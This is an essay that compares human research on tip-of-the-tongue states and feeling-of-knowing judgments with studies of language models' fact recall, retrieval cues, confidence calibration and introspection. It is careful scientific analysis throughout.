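In *The “Tip of the Tongue” Phenomenon* (1966), Brown and McNeill reported the first experiment on these states. They read 56 students the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan", "apse" and "nepotism", and asked for each word. Students who couldn't think of a word, but felt sure they knew it and were about to recall it, raised a hand. They then wrote down its first letter, its number of syllables and any similar words that came to mind. Finally, the experimenters read out the word, and the students noted whether it was the one they had been looking for.

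The students reported 360 tip-of-the-tongue states, on about 13% of their attempts. In 233 of them, the student either found a word or accepted the one read out, so Brown and McNeill could check the guesses. The students guessed the number of syllables correctly 57% of the time. Brown and McNeill give the same figure for the first letter, but the counts in their breakdown add up to 117 correct guesses out of 233, or 50%.

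The similar words students thought of support the same conclusion. When trying to recall "sampan", a flat-bottomed boat, they thought of "Saipan" and "sarong" as well as "barge" and "junk". Of the words they listed as similar in sound, 49% began with the same letter as the target word, compared with 8% of those they listed as similar in meaning.

Brown and McNeill suggested that memory works like a dictionary in which some entries are partly illegible. A student's entry for "sextant" might have the full definition but only "two syllables, begins with S, ends with T" for the word itself. Brown and McNeill saw that this made recognition hard to interpret, because someone with such an entry might accept an invented word like "sekrant" as readily as "sextant". They never tested this, but they doubted that the entries were so incomplete, because students sometimes recalled the whole word without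 help.

### What the feeling is worth

Brown and McNeill asked only students in a tip-of-the-tongue state for the missing word's first letter, so they couldn't show that people know more about a missing word in that state than outside it. Koriat and Lieblich (1974) added that comparison and found that people do know more in a tip-of-the-tongue state, according to Cleary and Schwartz (2025) in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*.

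Later work casts doubt on what that difference means, because people in a tip-of-the-tongue state offer many more guesses. Suppose someone guesses the first letter of 50 out of 100 words in the state and 10 out of 100 outside it, and a tenth of the guesses are right in both cases. They get five letters right in the state and one outside it only because they are more willing to guess.

Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary (2023) asked students general-knowledge questions in *On the relationship between tip-of-the-tongue states and partial recollective experience*. On average, according to Scientific American's *That Tip-of-the-Tongue Feeling May Be an Illusion*, students guessed the answer's first letter correctly about 11% of the time in a tip-of-the-tongue state and 8% outside it. They believed their guesses were right 58% of the time in the state and 7% outside it.

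Brown and McNeill's figure is much higher partly because they left out the 127 states in which the student never found or accepted a word. But even if every first-letter guess in those states had been wrong, about a third of all guesses would have been right, so the two experiments must have differed in some other way.

People can also feel sure that a word is in memory when there is no word to find. In 1998 Bennett Schwartz mixed ordinary questions with questions that have no answer, and people reported tip-of-the-tongue states for some of the unanswerable ones too. The state is still somewhat informative. Scientific American cites earlier research in which people picked the right multiple-choice answer 55% of the time after such a state and 42% of the time otherwise.

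### Meaning without sound

The most influential explanation of tip-of-the-tongue states is the transmission deficit hypothesis, which Deborah Burke and colleagues proposed in 1991. It assumes that memory stores a word's meaning and sound separately, with a connection between them. In these states, a person has retrieved the meaning, but the connection is too weak to bring up the sound. American Scientist's *Tip-of-the-Tongue States Yield Language Insights* gives the example of a teacher who can't name a former student but remembers where she sat and how well she did.

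Burke and colleagues thought these connections weaken with age and lack of use. In their diary study, younger adults recorded an average of 3.9 tip-of-the-tongue states in four weeks, and older adults recorded 6.6.

A rival explanation is that similar-sounding words block recall of the word a person is looking for. Gregory Jones reported in 1989 that people had more tip-of-the-tongue states when a definition came with a word that sounded like the target. For the target "alchemy", for example, they might hear "medieval forerunner of chemistry" and then see "axial". But a cue that brings people closer to a word could also produce more of these states, and Jones didn't report how often people found the target.

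Meyer and Bock (1992), in *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, therefore counted correct answers too. They gave 411 students 36 definitions, each followed by a cue word that resembled the target word in sound, resembled it in meaning or was unrelated. The similar-sounding cues had the same first sound, number of syllables and stress as the target. Students recalled the most targets after these cues and the fewest after unrelated ones. A second experiment gave the same result when the cues came after students had first tried to answer. Jones's result depended on a few unusually difficult definitions.

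Correct answers and tip-of-the-tongue reports together made up about a third of the responses, whatever the cue. This suggests the cues mostly helped students produce words they already partly knew.

Students who still couldn't find the word also guessed its first letter correctly more often after a similar-sounding cue (184 times) than after an unrelated one (134 times). But students often just copied the cue's first letter, which was right only when the cue sounded like the target. Once Meyer and Bock allowed for copying, the advantage disappeared, so the guesses gave no evidence that the cue had made part of the word available.

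### Why the right cue depends on what was learned

In 1973, Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson set out a more general principle, encoding specificity, which holds that a cue helps to the extent that it matches what the person stored when they learned the item. In their experiments, people studied a word such as "black" alongside a weakly related one such as "train". Later they saw "white" and wrote down words it brought to mind, often including "black". Many then failed to recognise "black" as a word they had studied, yet recalled it when they saw "train".

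This was a surprise because recognition is usually easier than recall. It means that failing one test, even a seemingly easy one, doesn't show that a memory is gone. Without independent evidence of what people stored, the principle is hard to test, because any cue that works can count as a match. Tulving and Thomson had that evidence because they chose the study pairs themselves. Researchers don't choose how a language model stores a fact, but they can find text that it probably learned the fact from.

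### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which nearly all developers include in their training data. One fact is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test whether a model has encoded a fact, they give it the article up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and ask it to continue. Another version ends with a question instead. To test whether it knows the fact, they ask four questions without the article. Two are direct ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two are reversed ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"), each in two wordings. The model gives eight responses to each prompt and passes if more than half of the gradable ones are right. Then

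encoded = the model passes *at least one* of the two article prompts

known = the model passes *all four* questions

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Smaller models more often had not encoded a fact at all. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, had failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the largest, which has 27 billion.

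Some of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of the six prompts, independently of the others. It will pass at least one of the two encoding prompts with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and all four knowledge prompts with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.66. It would then seem to encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, though no prompt is harder than any other. Results for the same fact are surely not independent, so the real effect is smaller. GPT-5 also failed on 17% of its encoded facts when only direct questions counted.

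Differences between facts are better evidence, because the same rules apply to all of them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages, nearly as many as the 99.5% from the most visited. But it could recall only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most visited.

The article prompts could also help a model guess. An article about a Manchester band narrows down the clubs where it might have first played. Calderon and colleagues tried to select only answers that a reader couldn't guess, and the smallest Gemma model's 85% failure rate suggests that the articles didn't make guessing much easier. But a larger model is also better at guessing. Articles about events after a model's training ended would provide a baseline for guessing, since the model can't have stored those facts.

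#### Reasoning as a way to remember

When Calderon and colleagues let models built for reasoning do so before answering, the models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall without reasoning. They recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. None of the questions needed several steps, so the researchers think reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. They compare this with a person who thinks of related things until a missing word comes back.

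With reasoning, the models gave the right answer more consistently, which is evidence against the explanation that reasoning helped by producing a wider variety of answers, one of which happened to be right. It is harder to rule out that the encoded facts were closer to being known. If a model already passes three of the four questions for a fact, it needs to improve on only one, and such facts are probably more common among the encoded ones.

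### Reversed questions

Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse" in 2023. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it correctly named the celebrity only 33% of the time. They also trained models on invented facts stated in one order, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models failed to produce the composer's name and gave it no higher a probability than a random name.

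Most of the models Calderon tested showed the same weakness on reversed questions. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. More surprisingly, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the models had to pick the right answer from four options, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models.

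Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions but can't recall it in one of them. People also recognize answers better than they recall them, and it's reasonable to take the multiple-choice result as evidence that the models store something about the fact. But it doesn't show that they have learned the connection in both directions. When "Oasis" is one of the options, a model with only the forward connection could start from Oasis and retrieve where the band first played, just as it would for the direct question.

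Berglund's models may have failed because the reversed question didn't give them the composer's name to start from. Researchers could test this by training a model on invented facts in one order only and then asking it reversed questions in multiple-choice form. If it chose correctly, recognition wouldn't require a connection in both directions.

### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, adapted the first-sound cue for language models. They put the first token of the right answer at the start of the model's response and let the model continue. The cue would reveal the whole of a single-token answer, so their main results cover only longer answers.

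They tested 16 models with up to 72 billion parameters on three sets of English questions. The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors, and more than 40% for 13 of the 16 models. It corrected about the same share of errors in the largest models as in the medium-sized ones. The cue can also make right answers wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected 46% of the wrong answers but made 5.5% of the right ones wrong.

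The first token matters so much because the rest of the answer depends on it. In Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty was highest at that token and fell sharply afterwards. The cue worked best when the right first token had already ranked high without it. Averaged over the 16 models, the cue corrected 66% of errors when that token had ranked second to fifth in likelihood, and 30% when it had ranked below the top thousand.

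Giving the model a random token as the cue lowered accuracy by 23 points on average, and a plausible but wrong token also lowered it. The cue therefore has to be right to help, but this doesn't show that the model had stored the answer. Someone who was guessing would also do better with a correct first token and worse with a wrong one.

Sok and colleagues mention encoding specificity when reporting that longer tokens help more than single letters. But a longer token reveals more of the answer whether or not the model has learned it. Calderon's article prompts are closer to what Tulving and Thomson meant by encoding specificity, because they recreate the conditions in which the model probably learned the fact.

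### Recall or a good guess

Someone who knows which cities have hosted the Summer Olympics, but not when, can still name the host of the 1900 Games after hearing that it begins with P, because Paris is the only host city that does. Sok and colleagues designed a control for this kind of guessing.

The researchers paired questions that call for the same type of answer, such as a person or a place, and gave each question both the first token of its own answer and the first token of its partner's. If the answers were Paris and London, for example, both questions might get "P" and "L", so each token was right for one question and wrong for the other. They used only questions for which the right token wasn't among the model's own likely candidates, and they matched the tokens so that the probabilities the model had assigned them were within a factor of 2.7 of each other. Then they measured how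 certain the model was about each continuation, using the average entropy of its predictions.

They reasoned that if the cue only narrowed down the options, the model should be equally certain after the right token or the wrong one. In the four models they tested, it was more certain after the right one for 60% to 67% of questions, where chance is 50%. This comparison has the same form as GY's choice between two intervals, so these percentages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 to 0.6, which means the models could tell right starts from wrong ones, but not well.

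The control rules out some simple explanations. For example, a token that leads to a confident continuation whatever the question can't produce the result, because it is the right cue for one question and the wrong cue for another. But the wrong token may fit the question less well in ways that the matching misses. Suppose the question asks which French novelist wrote a certain book, the right cue is the start of "Flaubert", and the wrong cue, taken from another question about a person, is the start of "Dickens". A model that hasn't learned who wrote the book may still be more certain after the right cue, because it has learned of a French novelist whose name starts that way. Matching the tokens' probabilities should reduce this problem, because the start of "Flaubert" will usually also be more probable when the model favors French names, but it probably doesn't remove it. A stricter control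 would use the start of another French novelist's name.

A separate experiment comes closer to that by having Llama 3.1 8B try every letter and digit as the start of its answer. When its own first choice had been wrong, the model was more certain after the right character than after a typical alternative on 83% of questions, but more certain after the right character than after its own wrong choice on only 40%.

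Sok and colleagues also compare the cue with written reasoning, which involves no hint. They had Llama 3.1 8B reason through each question 16 times and counted an error as recoverable if any attempt was right. Of the errors that the cue corrected, 77% were recoverable, compared with 59% of all errors. Sok and colleagues wrongly describe this standard as the one Calderon and colleagues use to decide that a fact is encoded. Calderon's test allows no reasoning and requires more than half of the responses to be right. The 16-attempt standard is also generous, since a model with a 10% chance of guessing right on each attempt would have an 81% chance of being right at least once.

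The overlap between the two methods is still evidence that many of the corrected errors were failures of recall. But the cue also corrected 27% of the errors that none of the 16 attempts solved. The model may have stored some of those answers but failed to reach them by reasoning, and others may have come from the cue itself. The control measures an average preference over many questions, so it doesn't show which corrections were recall.

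### Where the human comparison misleads

Burke's explanation requires a stage at which a person has the meaning of a word but not its sound. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, points out that a language model has no separate stage of this kind. He gave three small models descriptions of 200 everyday objects and searched their hidden states for information about the objects' names. He found some in all three, although one of his three methods performed close to chance.

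He then looked at objects that a model couldn't name but could match to the right description. If the model understood these as well as the objects it could name, a description and its paraphrase should have produced equally similar hidden states in both cases. In one model they did. In another, the hidden states were less similar for the objects it couldn't name, but this result didn't hold up under further checks. The third model had too few suitable cases. When he transferred the hidden states into another prompt, those from objects the model couldn't name raised the probability of the name less than those from objects it could. So they probably carried weaker information about the name, which doesn't look like the model had the complete concept and lacked only the word.

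The felt state doesn't carry over to models either. A person with a word on the tip of their tongue knows that something is missing and usually rejects the wrong words that come to mind. When Brown or McNeill was trying to remember the name of a relative's street, Cornish, he thought of "Congress" and "Concord" but knew that neither was right. A model that answers "BMW" when the answer is "Volvo" has given no sign that it registers the answer as wrong or missing. It better fits another case Brown and McNeill described, in which a person hears the definition of "sextant", thinks of "compass", and is satisfied because their idea of a compass is vague enough to match. That person may recognise "sextant" later, but they aren't in a tip-of-the-tongue state.

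### When a prompt reveals a fact and when it supplies one

Cues, and the contrast between recognition and recall, do carry over, because they require only a stored item and a test that can be made easier. But each way of making the test easier adds something that could produce the right answer by itself:

| Help | What it adds | How a model could succeed without having stored the fact |
|---|---|---|
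| A new wording | Almost nothing, if it means the same | By chance |
| Written reasoning | Only what the model itself writes | By working the answer out from other facts |
| The source text up to the answer | Related facts | By making an informed guess |
| The first token | Part of the answer | By finding something that fits both the question and the token |
| Multiple choice | The whole answer, among others | By eliminating the other options |

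Warrington and Weiskrantz dealt with this problem in their amnesia study by choosing fragments that people couldn't complete unless they had seen the words. To estimate how often a cue works when a model lacks the fact, researchers could train a copy of the model on the same data without the facts in question, or use comparable facts too recent for the model to have learned.

Let g be the share of answers that the cue brings out in that case, and c the share of the original model's errors that it corrects. If the cue always works for a stored fact, and the model had stored a share s of the answers it got wrong, then

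c = s + (1 − s)g, so s = (c − g) / (1 − g)

For Llama 3.1 8B, c was 0.46. Nobody has measured g, but if it were 0.25, s would be 0.28, meaning the model had stored the answers to 28% of the questions it got wrong. If the cue sometimes fails to bring out a stored fact, the true share is higher.

The baseline has to come from similar questions, because some cues reveal much more of the answer than others. In a question about the Volvo B58, giving the first token of "Volvo" as a cue would help even a model that knew nothing about buses, since the name is already in the question.

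Cues could also provide an independent check on probes. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt might bring out some facts that seem accessible only from hidden states. Among the questions a model gets wrong, a researcher could compare those where a probe ranks the right answer first with those where it doesn't, including questions whose right answer never appeared in 1,000 samples. If the same cue brings out far more right answers in the first group, and the questions in both groups are equally easy to guess, the probe has probably found something the model can use. If the cue works equally well in both groups, the probe's ranking is weak evidence of what the model can recall.

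## Feeling of knowing and whether the model can tell what it knows

People who can't recall an answer can often predict whether they would recognise it. If language models could do the same, researchers could check a probe by comparing the facts it finds with the ones the model predicts it will get right. But a person can predict correctly without detecting the stored answer, and psychologists took almost thirty years to show how.

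### Recall, judge, recognise

Most research on the feeling of knowing follows a procedure from Hart's *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (1965). People first try to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. When they can't answer a question, they judge whether they would recognise the answer. Then they take a multiple-choice test, where the options for the planet question are Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, Hart found that the judgments predicted fairly well which answers people would recognise.

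Researchers usually score such judgments with a statistic called gamma. They take every pair of questions in which the person recognised one answer and missed the other. The pair agrees with the judgments if the recognised answer had the higher rating, and disagrees if it had the lower one. Ties don't count. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree,

γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Suppose someone fails to recall five answers and rates their chances of recognising them at 80, 60, 50, 30 and 10 percent. They then recognise the ones they rated 80, 50 and 30. Pairing each recognised answer with each missed one gives six pairs. The recognised answer has the higher rating in four pairs and the lower rating in two, where the missed answer rated 60 is paired with the recognised ones rated 50 and 30. Gamma is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

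Gamma is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guesses. Without ties it equals 2 × AUC − 1, so like the AUC of a probe, it depends only on the order of the scores. If the same person had rated the five answers 98, 96, 95, 93 and 91, gamma would still be 0.33, though they would have been far too confident. Calibration is a separate measure of how well the ratings match the actual success rates.

In *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) asked 32 students questions until each had missed 21, then had them rank the missed questions by how likely they were to recognise the answer. The average gamma was 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.43), a typical result. The students did better than chance but ranked about a third of the pairs of questions compared in the wrong order.

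Some of the error comes from the test. The students chose the right answer on 49% of the questions, which had four options each. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know, they recognised about 32% of the answers and guessed the other 17%. Someone who could tell exactly which answers they had stored, and ranked the rest at random, would then have a gamma of only about 0.65. Nelson and colleagues also used a test without wrong options, flashing the correct answer for longer and longer until the student could read it. Students needed slightly fewer flashes for answers they felt they knew (γ = −0.16).

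### A directory of what is stored

Hart thought that memory includes a monitor that detects whether an item is stored, even when the search for it fails. Such a monitor would let a person give up early on a pointless search. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares it to the directory on a computer disk, which lists the files by name, so a user can check whether a file exists without opening it. If Hart was right, the feeling of knowing should remain accurate even when the person retrieves a wrong answer.

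Koriat objected that the usual procedure already assumes something like this. Suppose an experimenter asks for the name of the principality between France and Spain. If someone says "Andorra", the experimenter moves on. If they say "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asks whether they would recognise the right answer, which reveals that their answer was wrong. A person who hesitated between the two can then be almost certain of recognising the other name, without needing a monitor.

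Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) found that the number of other people who could recall an answer was a better predictor of whether someone would recognise it than that person's own judgment. Still, people have some information about themselves that others lack. In an experiment with 106 people, people predicted their own recognition more accurately than observers who had watched them try to answer, and those observers were more accurate than judges who knew almost nothing about them.

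### Familiar questions

The feeling of knowing may come from the question instead of the answer. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, gave people arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27 and repeated some of them many times. People had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it, too little time to retrieve it before choosing. They then had 1.4 seconds to begin their answer if they chose to retrieve it, or 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. Correct retrievals earned far more money than correct calculations.

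These quick choices were accurate. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009) repeated the experiment with slightly different time limits in *Knowing we know before we know* and found an average d′ of 2.17. Nine of the 35 participants never retrieved a correct answer in time, so the researchers analysed them separately. Brain activity differed between successful retrievals and calculations within about 180 to 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared.

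But the feeling of knowing depended more on how often people had seen the parts of a problem than on whether they knew the answer. After many rounds of problems such as 23 × 27, people saw some with the operator switched, such as 23 + 27. They didn't know the answers to these, but they were just as likely to think they did as with the original problems.

But they might have been retrieving the old problem's answer and mistaking it for the new one's. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, tested this by showing 25 people some problems often but letting them answer on only two of every seven occasions. On the other five, the screen went blank as soon as they had chosen whether to retrieve or calculate. People had little chance to learn these answers, but the problems became familiar. That familiarity predicted how often they chose to retrieve.

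Experiments with words support the same conclusion. In Schwartz and Metcalfe's *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, people learned pairs of words and later tried to recall the second word from the first. Rating the first word for pleasantness beforehand made people feel more sure that they knew the second, but they recalled it no more often. Producing the second word themselves, instead of reading it, improved recall without making them feel more sure. The results were less clear for general-knowledge questions. In one experiment, exposure to the answer also strengthened the feeling of knowing.

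In 1993 Janet Metcalfe, Bennett Schwartz and Scott Joaquim had people study lists of word pairs in which some first words appeared again with a different partner. Repeating a word makes it more familiar, but seeing it with a second partner doesn't help people remember the first partner. Feelings of knowing followed how many times people had seen the first word, not how well they remembered its partner.

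### Fragments, right and wrong

Koriat's own explanation is that the feeling of knowing depends on what comes to mind during the search. Someone trying to remember a name may think of a first letter, a rhythm or a face. According to Koriat, people can't tell directly whether these fragments are right, so they judge whether they know the name by how many fragments come to mind and how easily.

To test this, he showed 30 students strings of four letters, such as FKDR, for one second each. After 18 seconds of naming colours, they reported as many letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter but got nothing for a string if any letter was wrong, so they had good reason to leave out letters they doubted. They then rated their chances of picking the string out of a set of eight, and tried to do so.

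The average rating rose from 18 when students reported no letters to 88 when they reported four. Wrong letters raised it too. Koriat compared cases with the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the feeling was stronger when there were more wrong letters, though recognition was usually worse. Twice, a student reported four wrong letters, with an average rating of 90. Both times the student had recalled the previous string perfectly.

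The ratings were nevertheless good predictors, with an average gamma of 0.55. (The 0.55 includes strings that the students had recalled completely, so it isn't comparable with the 0.29 in Nelson's study.) They predicted well because 89% of the letters the students reported were correct. If most of what comes to mind is right, a person who only registers that something has come to mind will usually be right about what they know.

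The table shows how this works for a person who feels they know the answer whenever anything comes to mind. On the later test, they choose the right answer if what came to mind was right and a wrong answer if it was wrong. If nothing came to mind, they guess among four options.

| | 100 ordinary questions | 100 misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Something right comes to mind | 54 | 6 |
| Something wrong comes to mind | 6 | 54 |
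| Nothing comes to mind | 40 | 40 |
| Gamma | 0.93 | −0.50 |

The person does the same thing in both columns. They appear to have excellent insight into their memory on ordinary questions, but their feeling of knowing predicts failure on misleading ones. Koriat (1995) found this pattern with real questions. The feeling of knowing predicted recognition when the answers that came to mind were mostly correct, but had no relation to recognition, or a negative one, when they were mostly wrong. For example, "What is the capital of Australia?" is misleading because so many people think of Sydney.

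Familiarity and retrieved fragments can both contribute to a feeling of knowing. A person can judge how familiar a question is in a fraction of a second, and more fragments may come to mind if they keep searching. Neither requires a monitor that detects the stored answer, so an accurate feeling of knowing doesn't show that the person has consulted their memory of the answer.

### Familiar names in language models

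Language models have something that resembles a person's sense that a question is familiar. Javier Ferrando and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemma 2 models respond differently to known and unknown names. The researchers sorted films, songs, cities and sports players by whether the model could state facts about them. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a few active "features" out of many thousands, to look for features that were active for one group and not the other. Some features distinguished the two groups for all four kinds of name.

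These features also affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened an "unknown" feature, the chat version of the model declined to answer questions about people it knew. When they strengthened a "known" feature, it made up facts about people it didn't know.

Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku the same year. Features that lead to "I don't know" are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. The researchers invented a person named Michael Batkin and asked the model which sport he plays, and it declined to answer. When they activated the features for familiar names, it said he played chess.

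The mechanism also explains some ordinary mistakes. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous image recognition paper written by other people. Anthropic attributes this to the model recognising his name, which suppressed "I don't know" even though the model had no suitable paper to name. People made the same mistake with the switched arithmetic problems, where they recognised the terms of the question but didn't know the answer.

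This matters for any probe that predicts from a question whether a model will answer correctly. Models usually know more about famous people, so a probe that responds only to familiar names will do well on average. Researchers can check for this by asking several questions about the same person. If the model can say where Karpathy studied but can't name a paper he wrote, a probe for stored facts should score the two questions differently, but a probe for familiar names probably won't.

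A signal based on familiar names may also be a decent guide to which facts a model will recall but a poor guide to which facts it has stored. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly as many facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages as from popular ones, but it recalled far fewer of those from the rarely visited pages.

### Measuring a model's confidence

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed that the probabilities large models gave to multiple-choice answers roughly matched how often those answers were right. They also introduced P(True), which Gekhman and colleagues later used as an output measure, and P(IK), short for "I know". P(IK) is closer to a feeling of knowing, because the model estimates its chance of success before proposing an answer. The researchers trained an extra output to produce this estimate, and it was less well calibrated on kinds of question it hadn't been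 trained on. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters and is now mainly of historical interest.

Later training can worsen a model's calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before it was trained as an assistant, and much less closely afterwards.

A model may also fail to act on a distinction that a probe detects easily. In a 2026 experiment, Llama 3.1 8B received 3,369 questions from SelfAware, a collection that Zhangyue Yin and colleagues published in 2023. About 1,030 of them have no answer, for instance because they ask about the future or a matter of taste. A linear probe separated these from the answerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds. The model itself declined to answer 24% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals did not help distinguish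 the two kinds. Counting a refusal as a low rating and an answer as a high one gives a gamma of −0.08.

The gap is large, but it isn't a gap in self-knowledge, because whether a question has an answer is a fact about the question, and the wording often reveals it. A question also counts as "answerable" here if somebody can answer it, even if Llama can't, so some of the refusals on answerable questions were probably sensible. A fairer test of confidence would compare the model's refusals with its own success on each question.

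### Labels taken from a model's own hidden states

Several researchers have tried to test self-knowledge more directly by asking models about their hidden states. In 2025 Li Ji-An and colleagues borrowed a method from biofeedback, in which people watch a readout of their own heartbeat or brain activity. They ran sentences through a model and measured where each hidden state fell along some direction. They labelled the sentences "high" or "low" by this measure and put labelled examples in a prompt. The model predicted the label of a new sentence better than chance, and they concluded that it could monitor some of its own activity.

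Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the model could have done this from the text of the sentences alone. One of the directions came from a probe for moral violations, trained on pairs such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and the same sentence with "hated" in place of "loved". A model that detects which sentences describe something bad can predict the labels without any information about its hidden states.

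The first control was to train the probe on shuffled moral labels. The new direction still exists in the hidden states, but it no longer corresponds to anything obvious in the text. With these labels, the accuracy of two Llama 3.1 models fell close to what they would get by always choosing the more common label.

The original study found other directions with a method that identifies the main ways hidden states differ, without using labels. For these directions, Singh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the average of the input embeddings, the numbers the model assigns to tokens before its first layer. Given as many examples as the model had in its prompt, the classifier usually did at least as well as the model.

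They also re-examined a 2026 experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues about conflicting beliefs. It is one of the most direct recent attempts to find out whether a model can tell how strongly its own states favour an answer. Each prompt set a fact the model had learned against a claim in the text, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the hidden states favoured each answer, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group after 30 examples. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier that received only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome":

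| Model and answer | Always choosing the most common group | The model's own prediction | Classifier with two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, learned fact | 42% | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, claim in the text | 57% | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, learned fact | 42% | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, claim in the text | 57% | 42% | 50% |

The classifier did at least as well as the models without seeing the conflicting evidence, so a model could reach these scores from the names alone, perhaps because its hidden states favour well-known facts more strongly. The comparison doesn't show that the classifier used its information better, because its training data came from 450 cases rather than 30 examples.

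#### How much the controls rule out

Singh and colleagues say that a test of privileged access needs labels that share little information with the text and a lot with the hidden states. An ordinary run of a model can't meet this condition if it is taken literally, because hidden states never hold more information than the text they come from. The condition makes sense if it refers to V-information, the kind that a limited observer can use. A simple classifier should then be able to predict the labels from the hidden states but not from the text.

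The shuffled labels may also make the task too hard. The resulting direction is arbitrary, so even a system with full access to the hidden states might not find it among thousands of others from the few examples in a prompt. Researchers could estimate the difficulty by training a linear probe on the same number of hidden states and testing it on the same sentences. If the probe succeeded, the model's failure would be better evidence that it can't read that direction.

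A good prediction from the input also doesn't prove that the model lacks access to itself. Nelson and colleagues used the difficulty of the questions to predict what people would recognise, and did so better than the people themselves, but this didn't show that people's feelings of knowing contained no additional information. A better test would give one classifier the text and another the text plus the model's self-report, as conditional probing does with hidden states. If the report improves the prediction, it contains usable information that the first classifier couldn't get from the text.

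### Concepts injected from outside

The strongest evidence for introspection comes from experiments that change a model's hidden states directly. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic published the best known of these in 2025. He told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into them, and on some trials he added a direction representing a concept to their hidden states. Then he asked whether they noticed anything. The text was the same on every trial, so the models couldn't work out the answer from the words alone.

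Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and it almost never reported an injection when there was none. It sometimes reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an odd word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the hidden states for the earlier text, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word and to give a reason for it. The model evidently used something in its earlier states to judge whether it had intended the word, and altering those states could make that judgment wrong.

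Others have extended the first experiment. Theia Vogel found similar detection in an open Qwen model in 2025. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa trained a Qwen model to detect injections, and it caught 95.5% of them with no false alarms. Their result shows that a model can learn the skill, but doesn't show that ordinary training produces it. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2026 that models can tell something is unusual but can't reliably name the concept, and tend to guess common words such as "apple".

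#### Noticing that something is odd

Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect changes to their hidden states specifically or just anything strange. They added trials in which they left the hidden states alone but used the prompt to tell the model, for example, that it was obsessed with some topic. When the only possible answers were "injection" and "nothing unusual", Llama 3.1 70B detected real injections well and rarely reported one on normal trials, but it also labeled the strange prompts as injections. When they added "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance. Gemma 3 27B mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Qwen 2.5 72B hardly ever reported either kind of intervention.

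This is good evidence that these models can't identify where an anomaly comes from, but weaker evidence that they have no access to the anomaly itself. A prompt about an obsession also changes the hidden states, so a model that monitored them might detect something in both cases. Similarly, people can notice that they feel strange without knowing whether the cause is a fever or a drug. The results also varied with the wording of the prompts, and the researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

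In 2026, Uzay Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They found a group of components that respond to anomalies. They also found that adding a single direction improved reports of injected concepts by about 75% while leaving most of the underlying computation unchanged. As with GY's button presses, the model's failures to report injected concepts were partly due to its threshold for reporting.

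Singh and colleagues require more than this for introspection. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its hidden states, but nobody would say it is introspecting about them. In their view, introspection requires a second process that represents the first and can fail separately. The model gives a wrong answer if the first process fails, and a right answer with the wrong confidence if only the second fails.

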